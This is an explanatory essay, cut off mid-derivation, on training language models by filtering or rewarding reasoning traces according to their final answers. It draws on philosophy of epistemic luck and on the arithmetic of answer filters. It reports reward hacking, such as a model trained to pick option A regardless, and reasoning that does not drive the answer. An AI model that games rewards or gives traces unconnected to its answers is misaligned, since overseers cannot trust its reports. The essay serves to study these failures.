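# Selecting reasoning traces by their final answer, and the risk of rewarding lucky reasoning

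## How reasoning traces are kept or rewarded by their final answer

Language models that solve problems usually write out their working before giving an answer, and developers train the models on that working. Most training methods in use score the working only by its final answer. Suppose a model simplifies 16/64 by cancelling the two sixes, which leaves 1/4. The answer is correct, so a program that compares it with an answer key will pass it, and training will make the model a little more likely to write the same working again. But cancelling digits is not a valid way to simplify fractions. The same method turns 26/64 into 1/2, when the correct value is 13/32.

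A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its final answer. The model writes it one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, with some randomness, so two attempts at the same problem often produce different traces and sometimes different answers. Developers use this variety by sampling many traces for one problem and sorting them by their final answers.

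Developers select traces by their final answer because it is easy to check. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek had its model put the final answer to each maths problem in a box, so that a simple rule could compare it with the reference answer. For programming problems, a compiler ran the code against test cases. Derivations are harder to check because two sound derivations of the same result may have hardly a line in common. A trace that differs from a reference derivation may still be correct, so someone has to check each step. There are too many traces to do this by hand. DeepSeek trained an early version of its model, R1-Zero, for 10,400 steps with 512 traces in each, or about 5.3 million traces, some of them tens of thousands of tokens long.

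### Keeping the traces that end right

The simpler family of methods works by imitation. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, developers sample many traces per problem, discard those whose final answer does not match the reference answer, and train a model to imitate the rest. The answer filter is the rule for discarding traces.

An early and influential version is the "Self-Taught Reasoner" of Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*. Its basic loop runs as follows:

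1. Show the model a handful of worked examples, then have it write a trace and an answer for every problem in a training set.
2. Keep the traces whose answer is correct.
3. Fine-tune the original model on those traces. (Starting from the original each time, and not from the latest version, limits overfitting.)
4. Have the new model write fresh traces for the problems, and go round again until accuracy stops rising.

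This raised the accuracy of GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, from 36.6% to 68.8% on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. Adding a step that showed the model the answers to problems it had failed raised accuracy to 72.5%.

Zelikman and colleagues state openly that the loop assumes traces leading to correct answers are better than traces leading to wrong ones. This seems safe on average, but they also found its limits. A CommonsenseQA question has five options, so a model will be right about 20% of the time whatever it writes, and about 30% of the time if it picks the option closest in meaning to the question. When they made the sampling more random to collect more correct answers, they got many more that followed from incorrect reasoning, and the resulting models were worse. In arithmetic, the written working gradually became meaningless. They left filtering out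 bad reasoning as an open problem.

Yuan, Yuan and colleagues introduced the name and the plain one-round form in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2023). They sampled 100 traces for each problem in GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and applied the answer filter. They then removed near-duplicates by keeping one trace for each distinct list of equations. This barely changed accuracy but greatly reduced training time, because most of the correct traces were repeats. The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model got about 53 of its 100 traces right on an average problem, but only about five of those were distinct. Its accuracy rose from 35.9% after ordinary fine-tuning to 41.7% with its own filtered traces, and to 49.3% with traces pooled from several models. A 33-billion-parameter model gained nothing from its own traces because they were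 too similar.

Yuan and colleagues also ran the calculations in each trace through Python and dropped traces with wrong calculations. This checks the steps, but only weakly. A trace that cancels the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4 would pass, because 16/64 does equal 1/4.

Much of the method's current use is in distillation, where one model (the "teacher") writes the traces and another learns from them. In *Beyond Rejection Sampling*, Deng, Tong and colleagues (2026) describe rejection sampling as widely adopted for building such data, with correctness alone deciding what a model learns from. They object that the filter discards traces they think contain useful information about how reasoning fails, whereas the worry about lucky reasoning concerns the traces it keeps. DeepSeek's researchers also used the filter, collecting about 600,000 reasoning samples for the full R1 model by drawing several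 responses per prompt and keeping only the correct ones. They also removed traces that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs, but this checked legibility rather than logic.

### Rewarding the answer

The other family is reinforcement learning: the model attempts a problem, receives a score, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. An outcome reward is a score that depends only on whether the final answer is correct. The algorithm that made this approach popular is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which DeepSeek's researchers introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) and later used for R1. For each problem it goes like this:

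1. Sample a group of $G$ traces from the current model. For R1-Zero, $G$ was 16.
2. Give trace $i$ a reward $r_i$ of 1 if its answer is correct and 0 if it is not.
3. Subtract the group's mean reward and divide by the group's standard deviation. The result is the trace's advantage, $A_i$.
4. Update the model so that traces with a positive advantage become more probable and traces with a negative one less probable.

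The advantage is therefore

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Suppose 4 of 16 traces are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct trace gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If 12 of the 16 are right, each correct trace gets about +0.58 and each wrong one about −1.73. If only one is right, it gets about +3.87. The rarer a correct answer is within its group, the more strongly the algorithm reinforces the trace that reached it, whether the answer came from real insight or luck.

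When the traces in a group are all right or all wrong, every trace's reward equals the group's mean, and the model learns nothing from the problem. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) therefore uses only groups with at least one correct and one incorrect trace. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reports that many teams train only on problems that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time.

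The final step limits changes to the model in two ways. It caps how much credit the algorithm gives for shifting a trace's probability in a single update, and it penalises drift from a reference copy of the model. Later variants alter these limits or the normalisation. The variants in *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) include Dr. GRPO, which omits the division by the standard deviation, and DAPO, which loosens the cap. All of them still rely mainly on the reward for the final outcome.

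DeepSeek added a second reward, of equal weight, for putting the reasoning and the answer between the right tags. Neither of R1-Zero's rewards depended on whether the reasoning steps were valid. The researchers chose this deliberately because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could discover. The results gave them some support, as R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. But AIME scores count only correct final answers, so this gain doesn't show how much of the reasoning was sound.

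### What the two methods share, and where they differ

The researchers behind *DeepSeekMath* wrote both methods in one form, which makes the comparison easy. Leaving aside the brakes and some averaging over tokens, each trace $o_i$ for a problem $q$ changes the model's parameters $\theta$ in proportion to

$$c_i \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_i \mid q)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(o_i \mid q)$ is the probability that the model writes that trace, the gradient is the direction in which this probability grows fastest, and the coefficient $c_i$ sets how far to move in that direction. Under the answer filter, $c_i$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Under GRPO, $c_i$ is the advantage. Zelikman and colleagues had already described their loop as an approximation to reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 or 0.

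For any one problem, every surviving trace with a correct answer counts the same. Suppose one trace simplifies 16/64 to 1/4 by dividing both numbers by their common factor, and another gets there by cancelling the sixes, which is invalid. Training reinforces both equally. GRPO with an outcome reward also assigns the same advantage to every token in a trace, so the line that cancels the sixes gets as much credit as the line that states the answer.

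The methods treat wrong answers differently. Suppose the model cancels the sixes in 26/64 and answers 1/2. The answer filter discards that trace, so the model learns nothing from it. GRPO makes the trace less likely, provided that another trace in the group got 13/32. Reinforcement learning thus has a way to unlearn digit-cancelling that imitation lacks, but only if the training set contains enough fractions on which the trick fails. GRPO also makes the valid steps in a wrong trace less likely. In DeepSeek's own comparison on two benchmarks, GRPO did better than a version of rejection-sampling fine-tuning that drew its traces from the model as it trained. However, the GRPO runs in that test used graded scores from a trained reward model, so penalties for wrong answers may explain only part of the difference.

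Lambert places STaR, one of the early methods, among research that came before the modern reasoning models, but selection by the answer is still in use. In the November 2026 version of the textbook, the core of reasoning training is a cycle of sampling several answers, taking gradient steps towards the correct ones and repeating. Lambert calls reinforcement learning a "load-bearing component" of frontier model training. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) also uses the version of GRPO that combines the 0-or-1 reward with the group formula.

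Some developers use both families on a single model. Tencent's researchers, in *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), first trained a model for robots with GRPO, in groups of 16. They then had it write four traces for each of a large pool of questions, filtered these down to about a million examples, trained a fresh copy of the base model on them, and finished with more reinforcement learning. They did not reuse the traces from the first reinforcement-learning stage because, they said, these "entangle correct and spurious reasoning". In addition to the answer filter, they used a second language model to grade each trace for coherence and reject shortcuts. They also favoured questions on which the traces agreed, to guard against lucky guesses. Agreement gives some protection against guessing, but it would not catch a model that cancels the sixes, because that model gets 1/4 every time.

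The grading model in that pipeline is a step towards process supervision, which scores or rewards the steps of a trace as well as, or instead of, its final answer. *DeepSeekMath* tested a full version, in which a trained model scored every step and each token's advantage was the sum of the normalised scores for the steps that ended at or after it. A bad step could therefore reduce a trace's credit even when the final answer was right. For the reasoning tasks in R1's training, DeepSeek's researchers decided against trained reward models for both steps and answers, because in large training runs the model being trained tends to learn ways to get high scores without doing the task well, and because retraining the scorer takes a lot of compute.

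### Sound traces, harmless errors and lucky traces

A sound trace has valid steps that support its answer. A flawed positive is a trace that reaches the correct answer but contains an invalid step. Some flawed positives matter much more than others, and much of the disagreement over how serious the problem is comes from people counting different ones.

Some flawed positives contain only a harmless error, which the model corrects later in the trace or which the answer doesn't depend on. For example, a model might write that 64 divided by 16 is 3, check by multiplying, and correct it to 4. Or it might wrongly say that 64 is the smallest whole number that is both a square and a cube (1 is smaller), then divide correctly. A strict marker would object to both traces, but both reach the answer through valid steps.

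A lucky trace is a flawed positive whose answer has no valid support in the trace. The cancelled sixes are one example, and Zelikman and colleagues published several real ones. One CommonsenseQA question describes a squirrel running up to its home and asks where a small dog is likely to be barking. The model's reasoning was that squirrels are not small dogs, so the answer was "tree". The premise is true and the answer is correct, but the premise doesn't support the answer. An answer filter keeps this trace, and an outcome reward gives it the full reward.

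Training on harmless errors probably does little damage, and a model may even learn something from seeing an error corrected. Lucky traces are the concern, because a model that imitates them learns a method that does not work. It is unclear whether selecting traces by their final answer entrenches this flawed reasoning or gradually weeds it out. A method that does not work should fail on most problems, so over a large training set one might expect sound reasoning to receive most of the reward and the effect of luck to average out. But each lucky trace that gets through counts as much as a sound one, and each new round of sampling starts from a model that has already learned from the last.

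## What makes a correct answer lucky

A lucky trace reaches the correct answer without validly supporting it. Only some lucky traces could easily have ended in a wrong answer. A model that guesses on a multiple-choice question may well choose differently if it tries again, whereas a model that simplifies 16/64 by cancelling the sixes will get 1/4 every time. Philosophers have argued since the 1960s about what makes a true belief lucky, and some of their distinctions separate these two cases well. The distinctions apply to models, with the final answer in place of the belief, whether or not models believe anything.

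### True by accident

Many philosophers used to define knowledge as justified true belief, meaning that you know something if it is true, you believe it and you have good grounds for believing it. *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (Gettier, 1963) showed that this isn't enough. In one of its cases, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job, and he also happens to have ten coins in his pocket. His belief is true, and he validly inferred it from strong evidence. But he doesn't know it, because the coins that make it true are in his own pocket, and he never counted them.

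A trace can have the same structure. Suppose a question asks how many days are in the month after the one containing Bastille Day. The model wrongly recalls that Bastille Day is in June, takes the next month to be July, and answers 31. Bastille Day is actually in July, so the right month is August, which also has 31 days. Every step after the initial mistake is fine, and a marker who checked only whether each step followed from the one before would find no error.

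Many lucky traces are cruder than this. In *What Is Justified Belief?*, Goldman (1979) imagines a man called Nelson who believes a complicated mathematical truth because of "utterly confused reasoning". Unlike Smith, Nelson has no good grounds for his belief, so philosophers would classify the two cases separately, but the answer filter passes both.

### Safe beliefs

According to Duncan Pritchard, Smith lacks knowledge because his belief could easily have been false. *In defence of modest anti-luck epistemology* (Pritchard, 2012) argues that knowledge requires safe belief. A belief is safe if the person would still end up with a true belief in slightly different situations, provided they formed it in the same way (on the same "basis"). In Pritchard's example, Roddy mistakes a hairy dog in a field for a sheep and so believes that there is a sheep in the field. There is one, hidden behind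 the dog. If the sheep had wandered off, Roddy would have held the same belief and been wrong, so his belief is unsafe.

Safety comes in degrees. If a sniper's bullet misses one person by inches and another by several feet, the first person is luckier, because less would have had to change for the bullet to hit. Pritchard likewise allows no error in the situations closest to the real one and tolerates more error in situations further from it.

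Mathematical beliefs are a problem for this idea. 16/64 could not have equalled anything other than 1/4, so the belief that it equals 1/4 could not have been false, however the believer arrived at it. Pritchard responds by considering the other beliefs that the same basis would have produced. If you decide by flipping a coin that 2 + 2 = 4, that belief can't be false, but the coin could easily have led you to believe that 2 + 2 = 5. Zhao, in *A Dilemma for Globalized Safety*, discusses another of Pritchard's examples, a broken calculator that displays random numbers and happens to show 156 for 12 × 13. Some widening of this kind is necessary for maths problems, because their correct answers are correct in every possible situation. Pritchard's version is still disputed, and *Pritchard's Epistemology and Necessary Truths* (2024) argues that it doesn't solve the problem.

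Philosophers also disagree about how much error makes a belief lucky. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck* describes a proposal by Mark Heller, which requires only one failure in the relevant set of situations, and an earlier one by Pritchard, which requires failures in most of the nearby situations. Suppose the nearby situations are a model's 16 attempts at a question, and 12 of them are correct. The four failures make all 12 correct answers lucky on Heller's proposal, but not on Pritchard's earlier one, because most of the attempts succeeded.

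### Reliable processes

Under Goldman's theory, reliabilism, a belief is justified if it was formed by a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs. Perception, memory and good reasoning are usually reliable, while guesswork, wishful thinking and hasty generalisation are not. Since even good reasoning can lead from false premises to false conclusions, Goldman requires only that reasoning produce mostly true conclusions from true inputs, and that the inputs themselves were formed reliably. These two requirements correctly place the fault in the Bastille Day trace in its recall rather than its reasoning.

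Reliability and safety usually go together, but not always. In one of Pritchard's cases, Lottie and Luttie each hold a losing ticket in a lottery with odds of a million to one. Lottie concludes from the odds that she has lost, while Luttie reads the result in a reliable newspaper. Newspapers misprint results more often than one time in a million, so Lottie's method is more reliable. But Pritchard holds that only Luttie knows she has lost, because Lottie would have been wrong if a few balls had fallen differently, whereas misleading Luttie would have taken a string of mishaps at the newspaper. *Lotteries, Possible Worlds, and Probability* (2022) disputes that judging a belief by how little would have to change for it to be wrong has any advantage over judging it by probability.

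The same thing can happen with a trace. If a question asks whether a random fifty-digit number is prime, a model can answer "no" because fewer than 1% of such numbers are prime. It will be right more than 99% of the time without checking anything. A developer who cares only about accuracy on random numbers has little reason to object. But if half of the numbers in the next test are prime, the model will get half of its answers wrong.

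### The generality problem

Reliabilism has a well-known difficulty, which Goldman himself noticed. Reliability is a property of types of process, and each instance of forming a belief belongs to many types. *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (Conee and Feldman, 1998) gives the example of a woman who looks out of her window on a sunny afternoon and sees a maple tree. She is using a visual process, a tree-identifying process, a daytime process and a process of judging by leaf shape. She is also identifying a tree's species through a solid obstruction, which is generally unreliable, although here the obstruction is a pane of glass. These types differ widely in reliability, so we can't use the theory to judge her belief until we know which type counts. Conee and Feldman want a principled rule for choosing the type, one that gives plausible results and doesn't rely on some other standard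 of good evidence relabelled as reliability. They look for one in common sense, in science and in the context of the judgement, and conclude that the prospects are "worse than bleak".

The 16/64 trace shows how large the differences can be. If the process is "cancel the sixes in 16/64", it is right every time. If it is "cancel the digit that ends the top number and begins the bottom one", it is almost always wrong, because it works on only four (16/64, 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98) of the 360 two-digit fractions of that form that are less than 1 and contain no zeros. If the process is "write out a solution to a fractions exercise", it may be right nearly every time, depending on the model.

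This problem is less hopeless for a trainer than for a philosopher, because it is partly empirical. Training on the trace will strengthen some tendency in the model, which might be the harmless memory that 16/64 is 1/4 or the habit of cancelling digits. A trainer can find out which by asking the retrained model to simplify 26/64, where cancelling the 6s gives the wrong answer. The trace alone isn't enough to tell, because training on the same trace might strengthen different tendencies in different models, or in the same model if the rest of the training set contains different problems.

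### One-off luck and repeatable luck

The guess was one-off luck, which a second attempt at the same problem would probably not repeat. Cancelling the sixes was repeatable luck, in which a bad method gives the right answer to this problem every time but fails on similar problems.

If a model picks at random among four options, it will be right a quarter of the time, but the chance that it is right four times in a row is only 1 in 256. Resampling, or having the model attempt the same problem again, therefore exposes guessing quickly. It doesn't expose digit-cancelling, which gives 1/4 every time. To expose that, one has to change the problem, for instance to 26/64, where the same method fails.

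Each test assumes something about which situations count as nearby. Resampling keeps the question the same and varies only the random choices the model makes while writing. This is close to a version of safety Zhao attributes to Hirvelä, which considers only beliefs that answer the same question. That version is enough to catch the broken calculator, which might have shown 157 for the same sum. Changing the problem is closer to the version Zhao attributes to Timothy Williamson, in which a belief about a slightly different matter, formed in a slightly different way, must also be true.

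Neither test quite matches what the philosophers meant. Pritchard keeps the basis of the belief fixed, but resampling doesn't, because a new trace may use a different method. Resampling can also miss a lucky guess. If a model solves a problem properly in 15 traces and guesses correctly in one, all 16 answers agree. The other test requires deciding how far to change the problem. Replacing 16/64 with 19/95 doesn't expose digit-cancelling, which gives the right answer for both. If the problem changes too much, even a good method will fail. Zhao's paper illustrates this second danger with a woman who asks a customer in a football bar how a match ended. He tells her, correctly, that it was a draw. The customers there are reliable about who won but often wrong about exact scores. She seems to know that it was a draw, but a test that counted beliefs about scores would say she didn't. Zhao thinks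 that no way of drawing the line gets every case right, and attributes this to the generality problem.

A guess can also be repeatable if the model favours one letter. Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) produced this effect deliberately in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*. They turned GSM8K word problems into four-option questions and used GRPO to train models on 1,266 of them, always putting the correct answer at option A. They then tested the models on 135 other questions with the options shuffled. One small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, chose A about 99% of the time and got about 26% of the answers right, which is roughly chance. After training on shuffled options, the same model got about 67% right. The shortcut was also available to larger models from the same family, but they mostly kept solving the problems. Choosing A was right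 on every attempt at every training question, so neither resampling nor switching to another training question could have exposed the shortcut, but shuffling the options did.

In a similar case from Pritchard, René predicts tomorrow's weather by flipping a coin, and a helpful demon makes the weather match whatever he predicts. René's beliefs can't go wrong, so they are safe, but he doesn't know what the weather will be. Pritchard concludes that safety isn't enough for knowledge, and that being right also has to come from the person's own ability. The researchers' arrangement of the options played roughly the same role for the models in this experiment as the demon does for René.

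One-off luck has a moral counterpart, which Bernard Williams named moral luck and which he and Thomas Nagel wrote about in the 1970s. If two drivers neglect their brakes equally and a child runs in front of one of them, people blame that driver far more. Nagel and Williams asked whether the difference in blame could be justified. Similarly, a model that guesses blindly on a four-option question will typically get 4 of 16 attempts right, and GRPO then reinforces those four traces and discourages the other twelve, though the same process produced them all. The training case is simpler than the moral one, because the difference in score reflects nothing about the quality of the method.

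### Why the method matters once the answer is right

So far this identifies which correct answers are lucky, but doesn't explain why a trainer should mind, given that they are correct. Plato raised the same question about knowledge in the *Meno*. A true opinion about the road to Larissa seems to get a traveller there as surely as knowledge does. Plato's answer, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Value of Knowledge*, is that a mere true belief is easier to lose. If the road seems at first to lead the wrong way, a traveller who merely believes it is right may give up on it, while one who knows will press on. This explains why one-off luck matters, since a model that guessed right may get the answer wrong on its next attempt. It doesn't explain why digit-cancelling matters, because a model can use a bad method consistently.

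The value of knowledge is harder to explain if reliability is what turns true belief into knowledge. *Reliabilism and the Value of Knowledge* (Goldman and Olsson, 2009) sets out this objection, which philosophers call the swamping problem. Linda Zagzebski compares beliefs to coffee: if an espresso tastes good, it doesn't matter that an unreliable machine made it. Jonathan Kvanvig points out that a beautiful work of art gains nothing from also being likely to be beautiful. Likewise, a reliable source is valuable because the beliefs it produces are probably true, but once a belief is true, its source adds no further value. Knowledge would then be worth no more than a lucky true belief. The argument assumes that true belief is all that matters in inquiry.

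An outcome reward builds that assumption into training because it gives no credit for the method. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) applies this point to models that guess an answer and then verify it. Such a reward always favors guessing and verifying over giving up, and it scores an answer found that way the same as one the model derived. The paper conjectures that this is why models take such shortcuts, but leaves a controlled training experiment for later work. Some answers found by guessing and verifying are not lucky. If the problem is to find a whole number whose cube is 2,197, trying 13 and multiplying it out is a complete solution.

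Goldman and Olsson's main reply is that the value lies in what happens next. They accept for the sake of argument that reliability doesn't improve the belief you already have. What it does is make your future beliefs of the same kind more likely to be true:

$$P(\text{next belief true} \mid \text{true belief, reliable process}) > P(\text{next belief true} \mid \text{true belief, unreliable process})$$

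Their example returns to the road to Larissa, now with two forks and a navigation system in the car. Suppose, for illustration, that a good system is right 95% of the time and a bad one 50%. If your system is right at the first fork, you are on the correct road whichever kind you have. But your chance of taking the correct road at the second fork is 95% with the good system and 50% with the bad one.

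The reply depends on four conditions, which Goldman and Olsson treat as facts about ordinary life that usually hold:

- Similar problems come up again. This is true of nearly everything that developers train models for.
- The method is still available when they do. A model's parameters carry it forward, although later training may weaken it.
- People tend to go back to a method that seemed to work. In training the algorithm sees to this, because it makes the traces that scored well more likely.
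- A method that is reliable on one problem is reliable on similar ones. Dividing both numbers by a common factor meets this condition, and cancelling digits doesn't.

This seems to be a better account of why a trainer should care than of coffee. A good first cup is mainly a sign that the machine works and does little to bring about a good second cup. Goldman and Olsson leave open whether the two cups are causally connected at all. In training, the trace that the developer keeps does have a causal effect on later attempts, because it changes the model that will make them.

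But the third condition, which makes a reliable method worth rewarding, also applies to bad methods. The driver with the bad navigation system will probably trust it at the second fork because it got the first one right. He might have been better off with a wrong turn at the start, if that had made him put the device away. Similarly, a model's guess or invalid shortcut will lose reward or drop out of the training data if it fails, but becomes more likely to recur if it succeeds, which is why lucky successes are a concern.

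How much to worry depends on whether the model will use the process again. If a developer wants a single proof and has a program that checks it, it doesn't matter much whether the model found it by insight or by trial and error. And if training on the 16/64 trace teaches the model only that 16/64 is 1/4, the model has learned something true and no harm is done. Goldman and Olsson accept that when their conditions fail, knowledge has no extra value of this kind. Some philosophers, including Kvanvig, think that this defeats the reply, because they want knowledge to be better than true belief in every case. For a trainer, it can be enough that knowledge is usually better. But the reply doesn't establish how often the conditions hold for lucky traces in particular, or how much harm follows when they do.

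Other defences of reliabilism seem less useful here. Goldman and Olsson also suggest that people come to value reliable processes for their own sake, much as they value good motives even when no good action follows. That may explain why a teacher dislikes a fluke, but it is a claim about human psychology and gives a developer no further reason to dislike one. Goldberg, in *A novel Process Reliabilist response to the Swamping Problem*, appeals to the modal properties of reliably formed beliefs instead of conditional probabilities, roughly how those beliefs would fare in other possible situations. This would bring the value of reliability closer to the idea behind safety.

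### When the trace did not produce the answer

All of this assumes that the trace is the process by which the model reached its answer, and it may not be. For Goldman, whether a person's belief is justified depends on what caused it, and the person needn't be able to say what that was. People who have forgotten their original evidence can still be justified, and some calculating prodigies can't report how they do their sums.

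So a bad trace can come with an answer that isn't lucky. A model may have seen many times in training that 16/64 is 1/4, recall it, and write out the cancelled sixes only because a solution needs some working. The trace is lucky in the sense that it gives the answer no valid support, but the answer came from reliable memory. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) is too quick to treat cases where a model acts correctly but explains itself incorrectly as epistemic luck. Its reason is that the success came from mechanisms unconnected to the explanation. On Goldman's view that isn't enough, because the hidden mechanism might be reliable.

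A trace can also contain correct working that has little or no influence on the answer. In the always-A experiment, Mishra and colleagues found that some models worked out the correct number in the trace and then chose option A anyway, even though A was wrong. The mismatch is visible only because the answer was wrong. When A was correct, the output would have looked like a sound trace, even if the working had no influence on the choice. The problem is not limited to multiple choice. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) found tasks on which the trace hardly affected the answer.

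Resampling and changing the problem partly avoid this difficulty because they test the whole model, including whatever it computes without writing down, while reading the trace tests only the text. But the text matters to a trainer even when it played no part in the answer, since imitation and reinforcement both make the written tokens more likely. If the model had memorized that 16/64 is 1/4 and wrote out the cancelled sixes without using them, training still makes it more likely to write that line. It may not have memorized an answer for 26/64, and then the line could determine what it answers.

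## The mathematics of selecting traces by their answers

Selecting traces by their final answer can make a model's reasoning better or worse overall, depending on how often sound and flawed traces reach the correct answer. The arithmetic is simple for one problem and one kind of flaw. It gets harder when a model has several flawed methods with different success rates, or learns from many problems at once.

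### What the answer filter does to the mix

Suppose a model writes many traces for one problem. Let $p$ be the share that are sound, $a$ the chance that a sound trace passes the answer filter, and $b$ the chance that a flawed trace passes. $a$ can be below 1 because answer keys contain mistakes, and checking programs sometimes fail to recognise a correct answer in an unusual form. $b$ varies much more, from a quarter for a blind guess among four options to almost zero for a muddled calculation whose answer should be 48,613.

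The survivors are the sound traces that passed, $pa$ of the total, and the flawed traces that passed, $(1-p)b$. So the sound share after filtering is

$$p' = \frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)b}$$

With $p = 0.3$, $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.1$, filtering 1,000 traces leaves 270 sound ones and 70 flawed ones, which raises the sound share from 30% to 79%.

Suppose the problem is much too hard for the model, with $p = 0.01$, $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.05$. Out of 10,000 traces, 90 sound and 495 flawed ones survive. The sound share has risen about fifteenfold, from 1% to 15%, but most of the traces the model learns from are still flawed. People could therefore reach opposite verdicts on this filter, depending on whether they measure the change in the sound share or inspect the training data.

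Finally, take $p = 0.3$, $a = 0.9$ and $b = 1$. The value of $b$ would be 1 if every flawed trace simplified 16/64 by cancelling the sixes. Of 1,000 traces, 270 sound and 700 flawed ones survive, so the sound share falls from 30% to 28%.

The formula is easier to use in terms of odds:

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{a}{b} \cdot \frac{p}{1-p}$$

Filtering multiplies the odds of soundness by $a/b$, so it helps whenever $a$ exceeds $b$, however rare sound traces are. In the hard case, $a/b$ is 18. If the model learned to reproduce the surviving mix of traces exactly, and $a$ and $b$ stayed the same, a second round would raise the sound share to 77% and a third to 98%. The optimistic argument for selecting by answers is therefore that a few more rounds can make up for a low initial share of sound traces.

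The value of $b$ probably won't stay the same, because it is an average over different kinds of unsound reasoning, and the filter favours the kinds that pass more often. Suppose that 30% of a model's traces for 16/64 are sound and pass 90% of the time, 65% are guesses that pass 5% of the time, and 5% cancel the sixes, which always passes. At the start, $b$ is only about 0.12. After one round it is 0.63, because most of the guesses have gone and the digit-cancelling remains. After two rounds it is 0.97, which is higher than $a$. The share of sound traces rises from 30% to 77% to 82%, and then starts to fall. By the third round, the guesses have practically disappeared, but cancelling has grown from 5% of the traces to 19%, because its luck repeats every time on this problem.

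Traces with harmless errors pass about as often as sound ones, so counting them as flawed raises $b$, sometimes a lot, even when no bad method is spreading. To measure the harm, it makes more sense to count these traces as sound and let $b$ describe only traces without valid support for their answer.

### Why outcome rewards favour sound traces on average

GRPO weights traces by their advantages instead of filtering them, but whether it favors sound traces still depends on whether $a$ exceeds $b$. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, proved that when it does, sound traces have a positive advantage on average and flawed traces a negative one. They call this condition "logical coherence" and expect it to hold because pre-training on huge amounts of text has given models a strong tendency to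 reason logically. They also assume that the group of traces is large enough for the mean and standard deviation of its rewards to be stable, and that those rewards are not all equal.

The proof takes a few lines. Sound traces earn an average reward of $a$ and flawed ones $b$. The group's mean reward is the weighted average $\mu = pa + (1-p)b$, which has to lie between them. Subtracting it from each, and dividing by the standard deviation $\sigma$, gives

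$$\text{sound: } \frac{(1-p)(a-b)}{\sigma} \qquad \text{flawed: } \frac{-p(a-b)}{\sigma}$$

With rewards of 0 and 1, $\sigma$ is $\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$. The table applies these formulas to the three cases above.

| Sound share before | $a$ | $b$ | Sound share after filtering | Average advantage, sound | Average advantage, flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.9 | 0.1 | 79% | +1.18 | −0.51 |
| 1% | 0.9 | 0.05 | 15% | +3.59 | −0.04 |
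| 30% | 0.9 | 1 | 28% | −0.41 | +0.18 |

In the hard case, GRPO barely discourages flawed traces, because they make up 99% of the group and their average reward is therefore almost the same as the group's.

These are averages, but GRPO assigns an advantage to each trace. Suppose a group of eight contains two sound traces with the right answer, one flawed trace with the right answer and five flawed traces with wrong answers. The mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.48, so each trace with the right answer gets an advantage of +1.29 and each trace with a wrong answer gets −0.77. The six flawed traces average −0.43, which is consistent with the theorem, but the flawed trace with the right answer still gets the same advantage as the sound ones.

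The effect on the model depends on whether the six flawed traces have anything in common, even though the average of −0.43 is the same either way. If all six were guesses, the five failures outweigh the one success and the model will guess less. If the lucky trace cancelled digits and the other five made slips in long division, GRPO reinforces digit-cancelling and discourages the slips.

Real groups are also small. In the hard case, about 62% of groups of 16 would contain a right answer, and in nearly four fifths of those, every right answer would come from a flawed trace. The theorem still holds over many groups, but most individual updates would reinforce only flawed reasoning.

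Wen and colleagues acknowledge that $a$ may not exceed $b$ if the model picked up biases in pre-training that are wrong but happen to give the right answer. Training can then reinforce those biases. They suggest that correcting this may require learning from human feedback or from another model's traces. They also point out that the theory covers only the problems in the training set and doesn't guarantee that sound reasoning will carry over to new ones.

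The theorem is weaker than it first looks for two further reasons. First, the researchers expect $b$ to fall as training goes on, because spurious methods become rarer, but on a single problem selection pushes $b$ up. The 16/64 example showed this: the flawed traces that survive are the ones that reach the right answer. Second, the proof doesn't rely on any property specific to reasoning. To explain why DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses grew longer during training, the researchers replace "correct or incorrect" with "long or short" and use the same argument to show that GRPO will favour length if long traces succeed more often. The argument also applies to "cancels the sixes or doesn't". On 16/64, traces that cancel succeed more often than the rest, so GRPO will favour cancelling.

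### Which method wins

Following individual methods requires a model with more than two kinds of trace. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) built one in *Rate or Fate?* to study what happens when the checker makes mistakes, mainly in programming, where a faulty program may pass an incomplete set of tests. Their model groups the responses to a problem into "modes", or recurring approaches, and treats each mode as one arm of a slot machine that the language model can pull. Some modes are good and some are bad. The checker passes good responses at the true-positive rate and bad responses at the false-positive rate, and $J$ is the first rate minus the second.

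Take the simplest case, with one good mode and one bad mode. If $p$ is the good mode's share, the average effect of GRPO is

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \eta \, \frac{J}{\sigma} \, p^2 (1-p)^2$$

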